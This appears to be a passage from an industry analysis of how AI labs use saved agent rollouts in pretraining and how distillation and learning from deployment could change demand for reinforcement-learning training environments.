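One of Barber and Denain's interviewees expected this use to become more important as environments mature, though it "might not drive purchasing today". There are signs of it in large models. Kili Technology reports that DeepSeek pretrained its two V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, deliberately emphasizing long documents and records of agents at work. Kili Technology does not report how many of these records came from DeepSeek's own environments or how much they helped. DeepSeek's platform also logs every command an agent runs and its result. *DeepSeek-V4* describes using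 these logs to recover interrupted work, trace changes and replay sessions, but they could also supply training text.

Saved rollouts will not make up much of pretraining data soon. Xiaomi's came to about 100 billion tokens, equal to only 0.3% of its pretraining text. The same number of tokens would matter more in mid-training, making up about 5% of a set as large as the K2 Team's, which had 1.9 trillion tokens. Keeping only the successful rollouts would lower both percentages.

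Reusing rollouts this way makes the old tasks less useful for reinforcement learning, but the better base model may be able to learn harder tasks.

### Whether the rivals increase demand

Most of these methods get more out of each attempt, so a laboratory could run fewer attempts in total or train on more tasks. In experiments by He and colleagues, adding environments reduced errors much faster than adding rollouts, which favours training on more tasks. If Xiaomi's model attempted each task once, as in *Motif 3*, instead of 16 times, the same number of rollouts could cover 16 times as many tasks.

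Laboratories might want more tasks but pay less for each. A method that needed a quarter as many attempts would cut the estimated computation cost per task for MiMo-V2.6 from $156 to $39. By Mechanize's reasoning, that would make a $1,000 task even harder to justify. Demand would then shift towards tasks that models can generate cheaply, and companies that write tasks by hand might lose business even as the total number of tasks grew.

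Better training methods would also change what makes an environment valuable. Self-distillation works best when failures produce informative messages, so a detailed error log could be as useful as an accurate pass-or-fail grade. Combining specialist models by distillation lets a laboratory add a new field, such as accounting, without including the model's other skills in the same reinforcement-learning run. This makes new sets of environments easier to use.

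Some demand would still disappear. Distillation requires few tasks when a good teacher model is available. Thinking Machines Lab roughly matched a teacher model's mathematics score by training a student model on 5,120 attempts at a single problem. A developer that can distill someone else's open model therefore has less reason to buy thousands of tasks. Learning from deployment could also replace simulations of popular software where users respond quickly and mistakes are easy to undo.

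Programming meets those conditions better than almost any other work, so Cursor is among the companies best placed to stop building simulations. It released Composer 2.5 two months after describing its training on real users. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the model beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings on an independent index of coding agents. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Cursor* that the company credited larger-scale training, new learning methods and more advanced reinforcement-learning environments.
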